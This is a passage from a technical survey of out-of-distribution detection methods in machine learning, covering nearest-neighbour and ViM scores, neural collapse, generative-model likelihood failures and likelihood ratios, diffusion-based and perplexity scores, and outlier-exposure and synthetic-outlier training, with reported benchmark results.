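A detector can also do without the Gaussian model. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied a statistical test to the features of each class and found that they were not normally distributed. Their score stores the normalised features of the training images and measures the distance from a new image to the $k$-th closest of them:

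$$s(x) = -\lVert \bar h - \bar h_{(k)} \rVert, \qquad \bar h = h/\lVert h \rVert$$

When the score is the distance to the $k$-th nearest training image in feature space, a class may form a curved band or several separate clumps, as long as new ID images land close to training images. If $k$ is 1, a single odd training image can make OOD images near it look ID. Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 1{,}000$ for ImageNet.

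Normalisation matters here too, because ID images had longer feature vectors than OOD images in the network tested, and two long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. Müller and Hein found that this difference in length does not hold for networks in general.

On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR95 of 54.7%, against 87.4% for the plain Mahalanobis score and 58.4% for energy. Its FPR95 was 10.9% on textures but 78.2% on the Places scenes, where even MSP did better. Supervised contrastive training, which pulls images of a class together and pushes other classes away, lowered the average to 38.5%. Much of the result therefore depends on how the network was trained, which an engineer adding a detector to a finished network can't change.

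### ViM: a logit for "none of these"

Scores based on distance to the training data as a whole do poorly when an OOD image differs only subtly from one class. Virtual-logit matching (ViM) therefore combines features with logits.

It assumes that ID features lie close to a flat subspace with fewer dimensions than the full feature space. Wang and colleagues find this subspace by principal component analysis, keeping for example 1,000 directions. Whatever part of a new feature vector lies outside it is the residual $r$. They multiply the length of the residual by a constant $\alpha$, chosen so that on training images the result is on average as large as the top logit, and treat it as the logit of an extra class for OOD inputs. Ranking images by the softmax probability of that class is equivalent to using

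$$s(x) = \log\sum_c e^{z_c} - \alpha\lVert r \rVert$$

which is the energy score minus a penalty for leaving the subspace.

With BiT, an ImageNet network, ViM had an average AUROC of 90.9%, compared with 78.5% for energy alone and 84.1% for the residual alone. ViM did best on textures, at 98.9%. Two other scores beat it on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs. Those images had the smallest residuals of the four OOD datasets, so the penalty contributed least there.

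### Assumptions and costs

The last column of the table gives the average FPR95 that Müller and Hein measured on their 44 ImageNet models. MSP averaged 52.7%.

| Score | Assumed shape of ID features | What the detector stores | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | One Gaussian per class, all with the same covariance | Class means and one matrix | 42.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | The same, plus one Gaussian for all the data | Class means, overall mean and two matrices | 41.8% |
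| Mahalanobis++ | Gaussians with a shared covariance after normalisation | Class means and one matrix | 34.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | No fixed shape | Features of the training images | 48.9% |
| ViM | Close to a flat subspace | The subspace and one constant | 41.9% |

For a ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis score requires storing about six million numbers, and a nearest-neighbour search over all of ImageNet requires more than two billion. Searching only 1% of the training images, with $k$ reduced to 10, cuts the search's storage a hundredfold, and it hardly changed the results. Sun and colleagues timed the whole process at 7.0 milliseconds per image for MSP or the 1% sample, 10.3 for the full search and 35.8 for Mahalanobis. The Mahalanobis time probably reflects the implementation more than the method, because multiplying the features once by a fixed matrix gives every direction unit variance,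 after which the Mahalanobis distances are ordinary distances to 1,000 points. ViM adds about as much computation as the network's last layer.

### Neural collapse

All these scores depend on how training arranged the features, and late in training that arrangement can become very regular. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training image classifiers after they had stopped making errors on the training data. They observed four changes, which they named neural collapse:

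1. The features of each class shrink towards their mean, so the within-class covariance approaches zero.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and spread out at the widest possible equal angles. For three classes the angle is 120°, and for ten it is about 96°.
3. The last layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
4. The classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

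Tight clusters leave more empty space between classes, and an OOD image whose features fall there is easy to detect. *MahaVar* (2026) uses this geometry in a score based on how much an image's distances to the class means vary. An ID image should be close to one mean and far from the others, so its distances should vary widely.

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) gives the most direct evidence that collapse helps detection. Harun and colleagues added layers designed to collapse to the end of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Detection from these layers had an FPR95 of 65%, against 88% from the less collapsed layer before them. However, a small classifier trained on the collapsed features to recognise new classes made errors on 66% of images, against 42% with the earlier features. Harun and colleagues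 also scored images by energy, so their result may not carry over to distances. Their results for a small transformer support the link with collapse less clearly. The method lowered its FPR95 from 90% to 83%, although by their main measure its features were slightly less collapsed than those of the standard network.

Collapse can also harm detection. When the features of ten classes collapse fully, they vary in only nine dimensions and lose any information that doesn't help separate those classes. An unfamiliar object's features may then fall on a class mean, where no distance score can distinguish the object from a member of that class.

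The Mahalanobis score has a further problem because it multiplies by the inverse of a covariance that is approaching zero. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that features of test images may fail to collapse even when those of training images do. Ordinary test images could then seem far from every class. This may partly explain why, in Ren and colleagues' genetics network, the plain score's AUROC fell from 66.2% to 53.1% between steps 50,000 and 500,000 of training, while accuracy on test data rose and the relative score's AUROC did not decline.

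Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, added a training penalty that tightens a CIFAR-10 network's feature clusters and found that average AUROC fell from 94.8% to 93.7%. Both the difference and the study are small, and the detector had trained on digits from SVHN, one of its three OOD test sets. Researchers also disagree on how to read earlier results. Harun and colleagues cite work by Haas and colleagues on normalised features as evidence that collapse helps, while *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites work by Haas and colleagues as evidence that collapse-like features do harm.

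### Convolutional networks and pretrained transformers

In a comparison first released in November 2025, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used collapse to explain why scores rank differently on different networks. Their convolutional networks, trained from scratch, had collapsed much further than their transformers, which they had fine-tuned from pretrained weights. They measured the mismatch between class means and last-layer weights, where zero is a perfect match. The convolutional networks averaged 0.03 to 0.13 and the transformers 0.85 to 1.27, depending on the dataset.

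On the convolutional networks, the best scores for far-OOD data compare an image's features with a typical member of a class, the boundary between classes or neighbouring training images. On the transformers, the best scores were mostly those that measure how much of a feature vector lies outside the region that ID images occupy, including ViM. For data at a middle distance, one such score was best on three of the four ID datasets. The two groups of networks differed in both architecture and pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered.

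Mahalanobis++ beat the plain Mahalanobis score in 93% of comparisons on the convolutional networks and 61% on the transformers, but it was rarely among the best scores on these small datasets. On ImageNet it was the best score in 34% of cases, more than any other score, while the plain version was best in 6%.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to choose detectors from measurements of collapse, without OOD data. They fitted a selector on one family of convolutional networks and applied it to another, the ResNet-18. Its shortlists reduced the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55% to 80% compared with always using the best single score. On 47 ImageNet models, however, the selector did about as well as a random shortlist of the same length.

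## Density: scores from generative models

The scores described so far come from networks trained to classify. A generative model instead learns what the training inputs look like, without labels, and can produce new examples that resemble them. Many such models also give any input $x$ a probability density $p(x)$, whose logarithm, the log-likelihood, is an obvious score:

$$s(x) = \log p(x)$$

Training a generative model raises the average log-likelihood of the training data. Because a density must integrate to 1 over all possible inputs, raising it for some inputs lowers it for others, and inputs unlike the training data should end up with very low density. Christopher Bishop proposed rejecting low-density inputs in 1994. The idea is attractive because density seems to measure directly how much an input resembles the training data, which a classifier's confidence measures only incidentally.

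### House numbers and photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the idea on image models and found that it failed badly. Most of their experiments used Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow turns an image into a vector $z = f(x)$ through an invertible function, and $z$ has a simple density, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of the image then follows exactly:

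$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The second term corrects for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes the space around $x$.

They trained Glow on one dataset and measured bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

| Training data | Test images from the same dataset | Images from another dataset |
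|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap of 1.075 bits adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) reports an AUROC of 9.5% for likelihood on this pair of datasets, far worse than guessing. Reversing the score would not help in general, because a Glow model trained on SVHN correctly gives CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than SVHN images.

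Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same failure as in Glow with PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and with a variational autoencoder, which compresses images into a short code. The gap was present throughout Glow's training, and averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models barely changed it. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

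Part of the explanation is that SVHN images vary less. Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the log-likelihood by a quadratic around the average image, which is roughly the same for both datasets. For a version of Glow whose stretching term is the same for every image, they obtained

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{SVHN}}[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{CIFAR}}[\log p] \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right)$$

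The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in each colour channel, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the Gaussian for $z$, and the $\alpha$s depend on the model's weights. The right-hand side is non-negative for any weights. The approximation is crude, but it correctly predicts that making images greyer, which shrinks their variance, raises their likelihood.

### High density and high probability

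A point can have a very high density and still be one that the model would practically never generate. Take a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions:

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2 - \tfrac{3072}{2}\log 2\pi$$

A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, where the log-density is about 1,536 higher than at a typical sample. But a sample has almost no chance of landing near the origin. Its squared length is the sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so samples lie about 55.4 from the origin, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. The region near the origin has so little probability because probability is density multiplied by volume, and halving the radius of a ball in this space divides its volume by $2^{3072}$.

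Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that SVHN images are like the origin in this example. An all-black image has the highest density of any input tested on their FashionMNIST model, but the model never generates one. They therefore proposed checking whether inputs have a *typical* log-likelihood, neither too low nor too high. For a batch of $M$ inputs, the score is

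$$s(x_1,\ldots,x_M) = -\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H\right|$$

where $H$ is the model's entropy, estimated as the average of $-\log p$ over the training data. They set the threshold by drawing many batches from held-out ID images.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all SVHN batches of ten, while flagging about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. Needing batches seriously restricts the test's use, since most systems have to decide on one input at a time. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) applies the test to single images and reports significant gains, but only against SVHN and two kinds of synthetic image.

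The test also fails when OOD data have likelihoods typical of the training data. For Glow trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the log-likelihoods of faces and of CIFAR-10 images peaked at almost the same value, and no threshold could separate them. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images per batch.

*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) extends the idea with DoSE, which computes several statistics of the generative model and rejects inputs whose combination of values is rare. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) finds that typicality and DoSE avoid some of the worst failures of raw likelihood but remain biased by how simple an image is. CIFAR-10 images have a wide range of likelihoods, and some with plain backgrounds lie at the high end. Typicality tests also rely on the trained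 model's typical set, and *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* (2020) found that, on synthetic data, this set often had little overlap with that of the true distribution.

### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the trouble would remain even if the model's density were exactly right. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

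1. Whether something is an outlier depends on the thing itself and not on the format in which a computer stores it.
2. An invertible change of format loses no information, so a detector with a perfect model should give the same answer before and after the change.
3. Such a change does alter densities, and it can alter their order.
4. Therefore a threshold on density is not the right rule, even with a perfect model.

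As an example of step 3, suppose a sensor's reading $x$ lies between 0 and 1 with density $2x$. The density is 1.8 at 0.9 and 0.2 at 0.1, so 0.1 seems the odder reading. If we store $z = x^4$ instead, the density of $z$ is the old density divided by the slope $4x^3$, or $1/(2x^2)$. That is 0.62 for the reading of 0.9 and 50 for the reading of 0.1, so 0.9 now seems the odder reading.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that if a density is positive everywhere, some continuous invertible map gives each point any chosen density, as long as the chosen values stay above some positive minimum. Such maps can therefore produce practically any ranking of inputs by density. Typicality tests on single inputs are no safer, because in two or more dimensions a map can leave the whole distribution unchanged while swapping the densities of a chosen inlier and a chosen outlier.

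Step 1 seems right once the task is fixed. Step 2 is more debatable, because it demands the same answer under every invertible map, including ones no engineer would use. Someone could reply that pixels are a sensible format and that choosing them is a legitimate use of prior knowledge. Le Lan and Dinh would accept that the choice can be a legitimate use of prior knowledge, but they object that people rarely justify it. They also point out that pixel values already result from camera tuning and image processing that nobody designed with density in mind. In one of their examples, about one pixel in a thousand is white and nearly all the others are shades of black. The white pixels have the same density as the black ones because they occupy a thousandth of the volume, even though they look like the outliers.

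Step 3 holds only for continuous data. When a model gives probabilities to discrete values, relabelling the values doesn't change those probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge this and say that the choice of how to divide the data into discrete values raises a similar problem. But the PixelCNN in the 2018 experiments used discrete pixel values and still gave SVHN higher probability, so the formal argument can't explain that result. The argument shows that density *can* mislead in some format, but it gives no reason to expect house numbers in particular to get a high density in pixel space.

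The proof also requires the density to be positive everywhere. If the true density of OOD inputs is zero, it stays zero under any invertible map, so rejecting zero-density inputs works in every format.

### Model error and inductive bias

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, think that the CIFAR-10 and SVHN distributions do not overlap, since one would not expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution even with infinitely many samples. A perfect model of CIFAR-10 would then give house numbers zero density, and likelihood would detect them without error. On this view, the high likelihoods that trained models give to house numbers must come from errors in the models.

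They add that the typicality explanation has odd consequences. It requires SVHN images to be possible, though very improbable, draws from the CIFAR-10 distribution. In that case, no method can separate the two datasets perfectly, and a wrong model can detect SVHN images better than the true distribution can.

Adding even slight Gaussian noise to either dataset gives every image a nonzero density, as Le Lan and Dinh object, but it doesn't make the density of a house number high. If the noise has a standard deviation of one grey level in each pixel value, moving ten levels away from a photograph in every value lowers the log-density of the noise by about 150,000. Model error is the more convincing explanation for this pair of datasets.

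It leaves open why the errors favour simple images so consistently. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, look for the answer in the inductive biases of flows, meaning the kinds of solution that their architecture and training favour. They first show that the training objective does very little to constrain the density a flow assigns to OOD inputs. For any bounded density, there is another that matches it on the training images and is arbitrarily high on any chosen finite set of other images. Both have the same training loss, so something other than the loss must determine which one the flow learns.

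In some normalizing flows, each layer updates one part of an image using the rest, and the likelihood is high when the layer can predict the part it updates. This prediction is easy because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours in almost any picture. A flow trained only on clothing accurately predicted hidden pixels in handwritten digits. Large patches of one colour are the easiest to predict, which is consistent with the high likelihoods that flows assign to house numbers and flat images.

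Several experiments support this account. When Kirichenko and colleagues explicitly trained the same flows to lower the likelihood of one dataset, the flows could separate it from another, so they did not lack capacity. Passing each layer's prediction through a narrow bottleneck, which makes it harder to copy from neighbouring pixels, brought the likelihood of digits below that of clothing. But a bottlenecked flow trained on CelebA faces still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood.

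The largest improvement came from replacing pixels with 1,792 features from a classifier pretrained on ImageNet. Flows trained on the features of CelebA or SVHN had AUROCs close to 100%. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the OOD data, the AUROC was 73%, much higher than with pixels but well below the 93.9% that Lee and colleagues reported for the Mahalanobis distance in a CIFAR-10 classifier. Flows also behaved as expected on tables of measurements, and *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) examines this difference from images.

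The two explanations are compatible, since Zhang and colleagues locate the fault in the model's density and Kirichenko and colleagues explain how that density is wrong. Together they suggest that a higher likelihood on test images need not improve detection, because a model can get better at predicting local texture without learning what the pictures show. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) suggests that fully trained models may not be the best detectors.

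### Likelihood ratios and input complexity

A more practical response is to compare the model's likelihood with that of a second, less specific model:

$$s(x) = \log p(x) - \log r(x)$$

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* gets $r$ by training the same kind of model on randomly perturbed copies of the training images. The perturbation should damage the objects more than the background, so the second model mostly learns background statistics, and subtracting its log-likelihood from the first model's leaves the foreground's contribution. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the method raised AUROC from 9.5% to 93.1%. Ensembles of classifiers, which need labels, did slightly better, at 93.7% to 94.6%.

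Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, offer a neat account of why ratios help. For inputs from any source $Q$, the average log-likelihood splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p(x)] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\Vert\,p) - H(Q)$$

The first part measures how far the source is from the model, which is what a detector should measure. The second is the entropy of the source, which is lower for simpler data. Suppose the model matches the training data perfectly and their entropy is 10,000 bits, so their average log-likelihood is −10,000. A simpler source with an entropy of 6,000 bits, at a divergence of 1,000 from the model, averages −7,000 and looks more familiar than the training data. In a ratio the entropy appears in both terms and cancels:

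$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p(x) - \log r(x)] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\Vert\,r) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\Vert\,p)$$

Ratios also escape the coordinate argument, because a change of format multiplies both densities by the same factor.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, avoid training a second model. They estimate an image's complexity by compressing it, for instance as a PNG file, and use the file size to correct the likelihood. If the compressed image takes $L(x)$ bits, the score is $\log_2 p(x) + L(x)$, which is how many fewer bits the model needs than the compressor. For Glow, the reported averages of $-\log_2 p(x)$ are about 10,600 bits for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 7,300 for a house number. If the files took 18,000 and 12,000 bits, the scores would be 7,400 and 4,700, and the photograph would rank first.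 This score is also a likelihood ratio, with the compressor in the role of $r$.

Ratios require a guess about the inputs they should reject. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, regard this as a strength. In their view, the ratio is the principled method, plain density was never sound, and the published methods differ mainly in how they construct the second distribution, $r$. A ratio is optimal when OOD inputs come from $r$, but it loses accuracy on inputs that come from elsewhere. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, found that methods trained on perturbed inputs as stand-in outliers fail on certain OOD datasets. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem mention a report that ratios of this kind work poorly with variational autoencoders.

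### Scores from diffusion models

Diffusion models learn to undo noise. Training adds noise to images in many small steps, and the network learns to estimate, at each noise level $t$, the gradient $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$, which points towards more probable images. (Statisticians call this gradient the score function, which has nothing to do with a detector's score.)

*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) shows that an image's complexity strongly affects its likelihood under a diffusion model, as it does in earlier generative models. The effect comes through the contributions to the likelihood from low noise levels, and the paper proposes a ratio to correct for it.

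Most diffusion detectors use reconstruction instead. They add noise to an image, use the model to remove it and compare the result with the original. A model trained on faces should restore a face well and turn other things into something more like a face. The amount of noise matters because the model can restore almost any image if there is very little noise, and turns even an ID image into a different one if there is a lot. Running the model at many noise levels is slow.

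*SCOPED* (Barkley and Culbertson, 2025) cuts the number of passes through the network by about a factor of ten while coming close to the accuracy of the strongest diffusion detectors. Its statistic combines the squared length of the log-density's gradient with the trace of the gradient's Jacobian, which measures how the log-density curves. For the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian, the gradient is $-x$, so its squared length is about 3,072 at a typical sample and zero at the origin, while the trace is −3,072 everywhere. The two roughly cancel at typical samples but not at the origin, so together they distinguish the origin from typical samples even though it has the highest density.

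Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object to reducing OOD detection to a single score. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, several standard detectors separated ID from OOD images well but gave very similar scores to different kinds of OOD image. This is a problem if corrupted images should be cleaned and new classes should be learned. Their method, DISC, compares images with their denoised versions at several noise levels, using several measures of similarity. It matches or beats the best detectors and can also classify the kind of shift.

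Small shifts from the ID data remain hard to detect. *DUO* (2026) combines reconstruction error with a measure of the network's sensitivity, and tests the method on images and on recorded movements of simulated robots. It did little better than chance when the OOD recordings came from a moderately skilled controller and the ID data were a mixture that already contained similar recordings. By most definitions those recordings were hardly OOD, so the poor result may be due as much to the test as to the detector.

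### Models that generate text

A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. Perplexity summarises these probabilities for a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

Perplexity is likelihood adjusted for length, and it is low when a text is easy to predict. As a test for unfamiliar inputs, it can mislead in the same way as likelihood. A text that repeats one sentence over and over soon becomes easy to predict, whatever its subject, much like an image of a single colour. It can therefore have a lower perplexity than a varied, well-written text on a familiar subject.

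Perplexity also depends on how the text is divided into tokens, which is one of the arbitrary choices that Le Lan and Dinh list for discrete data. A word with a total probability of 1/400 has a perplexity of 400 if it counts as one token and 20 if it counts as two.

The perplexity of the model's own output can also be low when the output is useless. A model asked to summarise a kind of document absent from its training data may produce a stock sentence that would suit almost any document. The perplexity is low because every word is predictable. A correct answer that could be worded in many ways gets a higher perplexity because the probability is spread over the alternatives.

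Embedding distance instead measures how familiar the input is. A translation system, for example, turns each token of the source sentence into a feature vector. The detector can average these vectors into one point per sentence and measure how far that point lies from the training sentences, for instance by the Mahalanobis distance. As in the relative Mahalanobis score, it can also subtract the distance to a second Gaussian, here fitted to a broad collection of text. Up to a constant and a factor of two, the result is again a log-likelihood ratio, but between two feature densities.

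The system abstains when the input is too far from the training data. For the remaining inputs, perplexity may still help to identify the outputs about which the model was least certain. Distance alone would miss these, since a model can make mistakes on sentences very similar to its training data. But perplexity averages over tokens, so one unfamiliar drug name in a long and otherwise ordinary medical report barely changes the score, even though it may be the most important word.

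## How much a detector must know about what it should reject

A likelihood ratio depends on a guess about the inputs the detector should reject. Scores based on confidence or distance need only ID data, so they seem to avoid this guess. Still, training a network with examples of outliers can greatly improve detection, and theoretical work suggests why ID data alone are often not enough.

### Outlier exposure

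Confidence scores rely on the network dividing its probability evenly when no class fits, which ordinary training does nothing to ensure. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, train for it directly. They take a classifier with $K$ classes, add a dataset of outliers, and minimise

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]}_{\text{classify ID inputs}} \;+\; \lambda\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]}_{\text{spread probability on outliers}}$$

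The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is lowest when the network gives an outlier $x'$ the same probability for every class. With ten classes, the second term is 2.30 for an even split and 6.12 when one class gets 99% and the others share the rest equally. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images and 1 for text. The detector still uses MSP as its score.

For the CIFAR classifiers, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, and the OOD test sets came from other datasets. Average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100. For a classifier of newsgroup posts given Wikipedia sentences as outliers, it rose from 82.7% to 97.7%.

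Outlier exposure assumes that whatever separates the supplied outliers from the ID data will also separate future ones. Whether this holds depends on which outliers are supplied. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to ID images, the network memorised the noise pattern and detected new kinds of OOD image no better than before. More varied outliers helped up to a point. When the researchers exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to 10, 30 or 50 classes from CIFAR-100, the area under the precision-recall curve, which takes into account how rare outliers are, was 78.5%, 85.1% and 85.3% respectively. The number of images mattered less, since 50,000 of the 80 million web pictures worked almost as well as larger samples.

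A network learns little from outliers that are too easy to recognise. The Wikipedia sentences worked much better after preprocessing made them more like the ID text, because the network could otherwise pick them out by superficial cues. But giving more weight to difficult outliers slightly worsened the detection of plain noise, so the training outliers also need to be varied.

Training on outliers also partly fixes likelihood scores. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a PixelCNN++ to give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than outliers, which raised its AUROC against SVHN from 15.8% to 75.8%.

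Training with outliers can improve detection but reduce accuracy on known classes. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a set of ImageNet-style pictures as outliers. Detection improved on most datasets of new classes, though not on handwritten digits. But accuracy on known classes under covariate shift, such as blurred or noisy CIFAR-10 images, fell by more than 10%, and accuracy on ordinary ID images also fell. This makes sense, because a network trained to be uncertain about pictures slightly unlike its training data may also be uncertain about a blurred truck. Hendrycks and colleagues had chosen $\lambda$ to keep the loss of ID accuracy negligible, and they mostly fine-tuned already trained networks briefly instead of training with outliers for 100 epochs. How much accuracy falls therefore probably depends on the set-up.

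### An extra class

A network could instead have an extra output for "none of these", trained on the outliers like any other class. Hendrycks and colleagues tried this and found it less effective than spreading the probability over the ordinary classes. One plausible reason is that an unfamiliar object has to resemble the training outliers to activate the extra output, whereas a low top probability requires only that no known class fits well.

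An experiment by Li and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. The method works if future outliers resemble the extra-class examples used in training, which engineers can rarely guarantee.

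### Synthetic outliers

Collecting outliers takes work, and someone has to check that none of them shows an ID class. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, generate them from the ID data instead. They do this in the space of features, which has far fewer dimensions than the space of pixels. As in the Mahalanobis score, they fit a Gaussian with mean $\mu_c$ and a shared covariance $\Sigma$ to the features of each class $c$. They then draw points from it and keep only those with a very low density:

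$$v \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_c, \Sigma), \qquad \text{keep } v \text{ if } p_c(v) < \epsilon$$

An added loss trains the network to separate these points from real features by their energy.

VOS's synthetic points lie only just outside the training data. In 500 dimensions, a typical draw from the Gaussian model is about 22.4 standard deviations from the mean, and even the most distant draw in ten thousand is only about 12% farther out. VOS therefore relies on a tight boundary around each class to exclude everything beyond these points, and it also relies on the Gaussian model being accurate.

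Du and colleagues tested VOS on object detectors, which find and label each object in a scene. This suits driving, where a moose may be the only unfamiliar object. They trained a detector on road scenes and tested it on unfamiliar objects from the MS-COCO dataset. FPR95 was 44.3% with VOS, down from 60.1% with the energy score, and accuracy on known objects did not change.

Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (NPOS), drop the Gaussian model. They select the training images whose features are farthest from their $k$-th nearest neighbour, scatter random points around those features, and keep the points farthest from the training data. In tests with 100 ImageNet classes, they fine-tuned CLIP, a model already trained on web images and captions. Average FPR95 was 5.8% with NPOS, 19.2% with VOS and 41.9% with ordinary fine-tuning and MSP.

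Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, turn synthetic features back into pictures. They look for ID features that need the fewest small steps to change the predicted class, push them across that boundary and slightly beyond it, and have a diffusion model draw the result. The classifier then trains on these pictures as outliers. The table shows their FPR95 values with CIFAR-100 as the ID data:

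| OOD images | MSP | VOS | NPOS | BOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | 87.4% | 78.5% | 11.1% | 5.4% |
| Places365 scenes | 81.7% | 84.6% | 79.1% | 40.6% |
| Textures | 79.4% | 75.4% | 35.2% | 5.1% |
| Average over five datasets | 80.2% | 74.0% | 46.7% | 10.7% |

The advantage was much smaller on 100 ImageNet classes, where BOOD averaged 35.4%, NPOS 44.0% and MSP 48.1%. With these classes, BOOD had an FPR95 of 51.9% on textures, while the plain nearest-neighbour score, which uses no outliers, had 12.9%. NPOS also did far worse in these tests than in its own paper, so its benefit seems to depend heavily on the network and the set-up.

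BOOD starts from the boundary between two known classes, such as cat and dog, rather than the boundary between known and unknown, so a feature pushed from cat towards dog may simply represent a dog. The success on CIFAR-100 suggests that many of the generated pictures are useful anyway, perhaps partly because the diffusion model was trained on a vast range of images. If so, the synthetic outliers still contain information from outside the ID data.

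### Learning from the inputs that arrive

A deployed classifier receives real outliers every day, mixed with ID inputs and without labels. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, use this stream to train a detector. Their method, WOODS, assumes that the stream is a mixture

$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{in}} + \pi\,P_{\text{out}}$$

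where $\pi$ is the unknown share of outliers. WOODS minimises the share of the stream that the detector accepts, under two constraints. The detector may reject at most a share $\alpha$ of the labelled ID data, and the classifier must stay accurate.

Suppose 1,000 inputs arrive, 100 of them outliers, and $\alpha$ is 5%. A detector that rejects 45 ID inputs and no outliers accepts 955 inputs, while one that also rejects all the outliers accepts 855. The constraint limits how many ID inputs the detector can reject, so it can accept far fewer than 955 inputs only by rejecting outliers. The detector can therefore learn to recognise outliers without anyone labelling them.

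Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove a bound on how far the resulting detector can fall short of the best possible one. The bound is proportional to $1/\pi$, so the method needs more data when outliers are rare. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, its average FPR95 was 48 points lower than that of a strong baseline trained on ID data alone and 7 points lower than that of outlier exposure.

Much of the evidence for WOODS comes from tests on kinds of outlier that were already in its unlabelled data. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024), which follows the same experimental set-up, gives the example of mixing SVHN digits into the unlabelled data and then testing on SVHN. This is reasonable if future outliers will resemble those already seen, but it doesn't measure how well the method detects a kind of outlier that has never appeared in the unlabelled data. Katz-Samuels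 and colleagues treat that as a separate setting.

The mixture may also be artificial. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) tests WOODS with plant-disease classifiers on a stream of about equal parts plant photographs and pictures from ImageNet-O, a general-purpose OOD dataset. Farmers would probably send such a classifier fewer outliers, and some would be diseases it has no label for, which are harder to tell from the ID data.

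### When ID data can be enough

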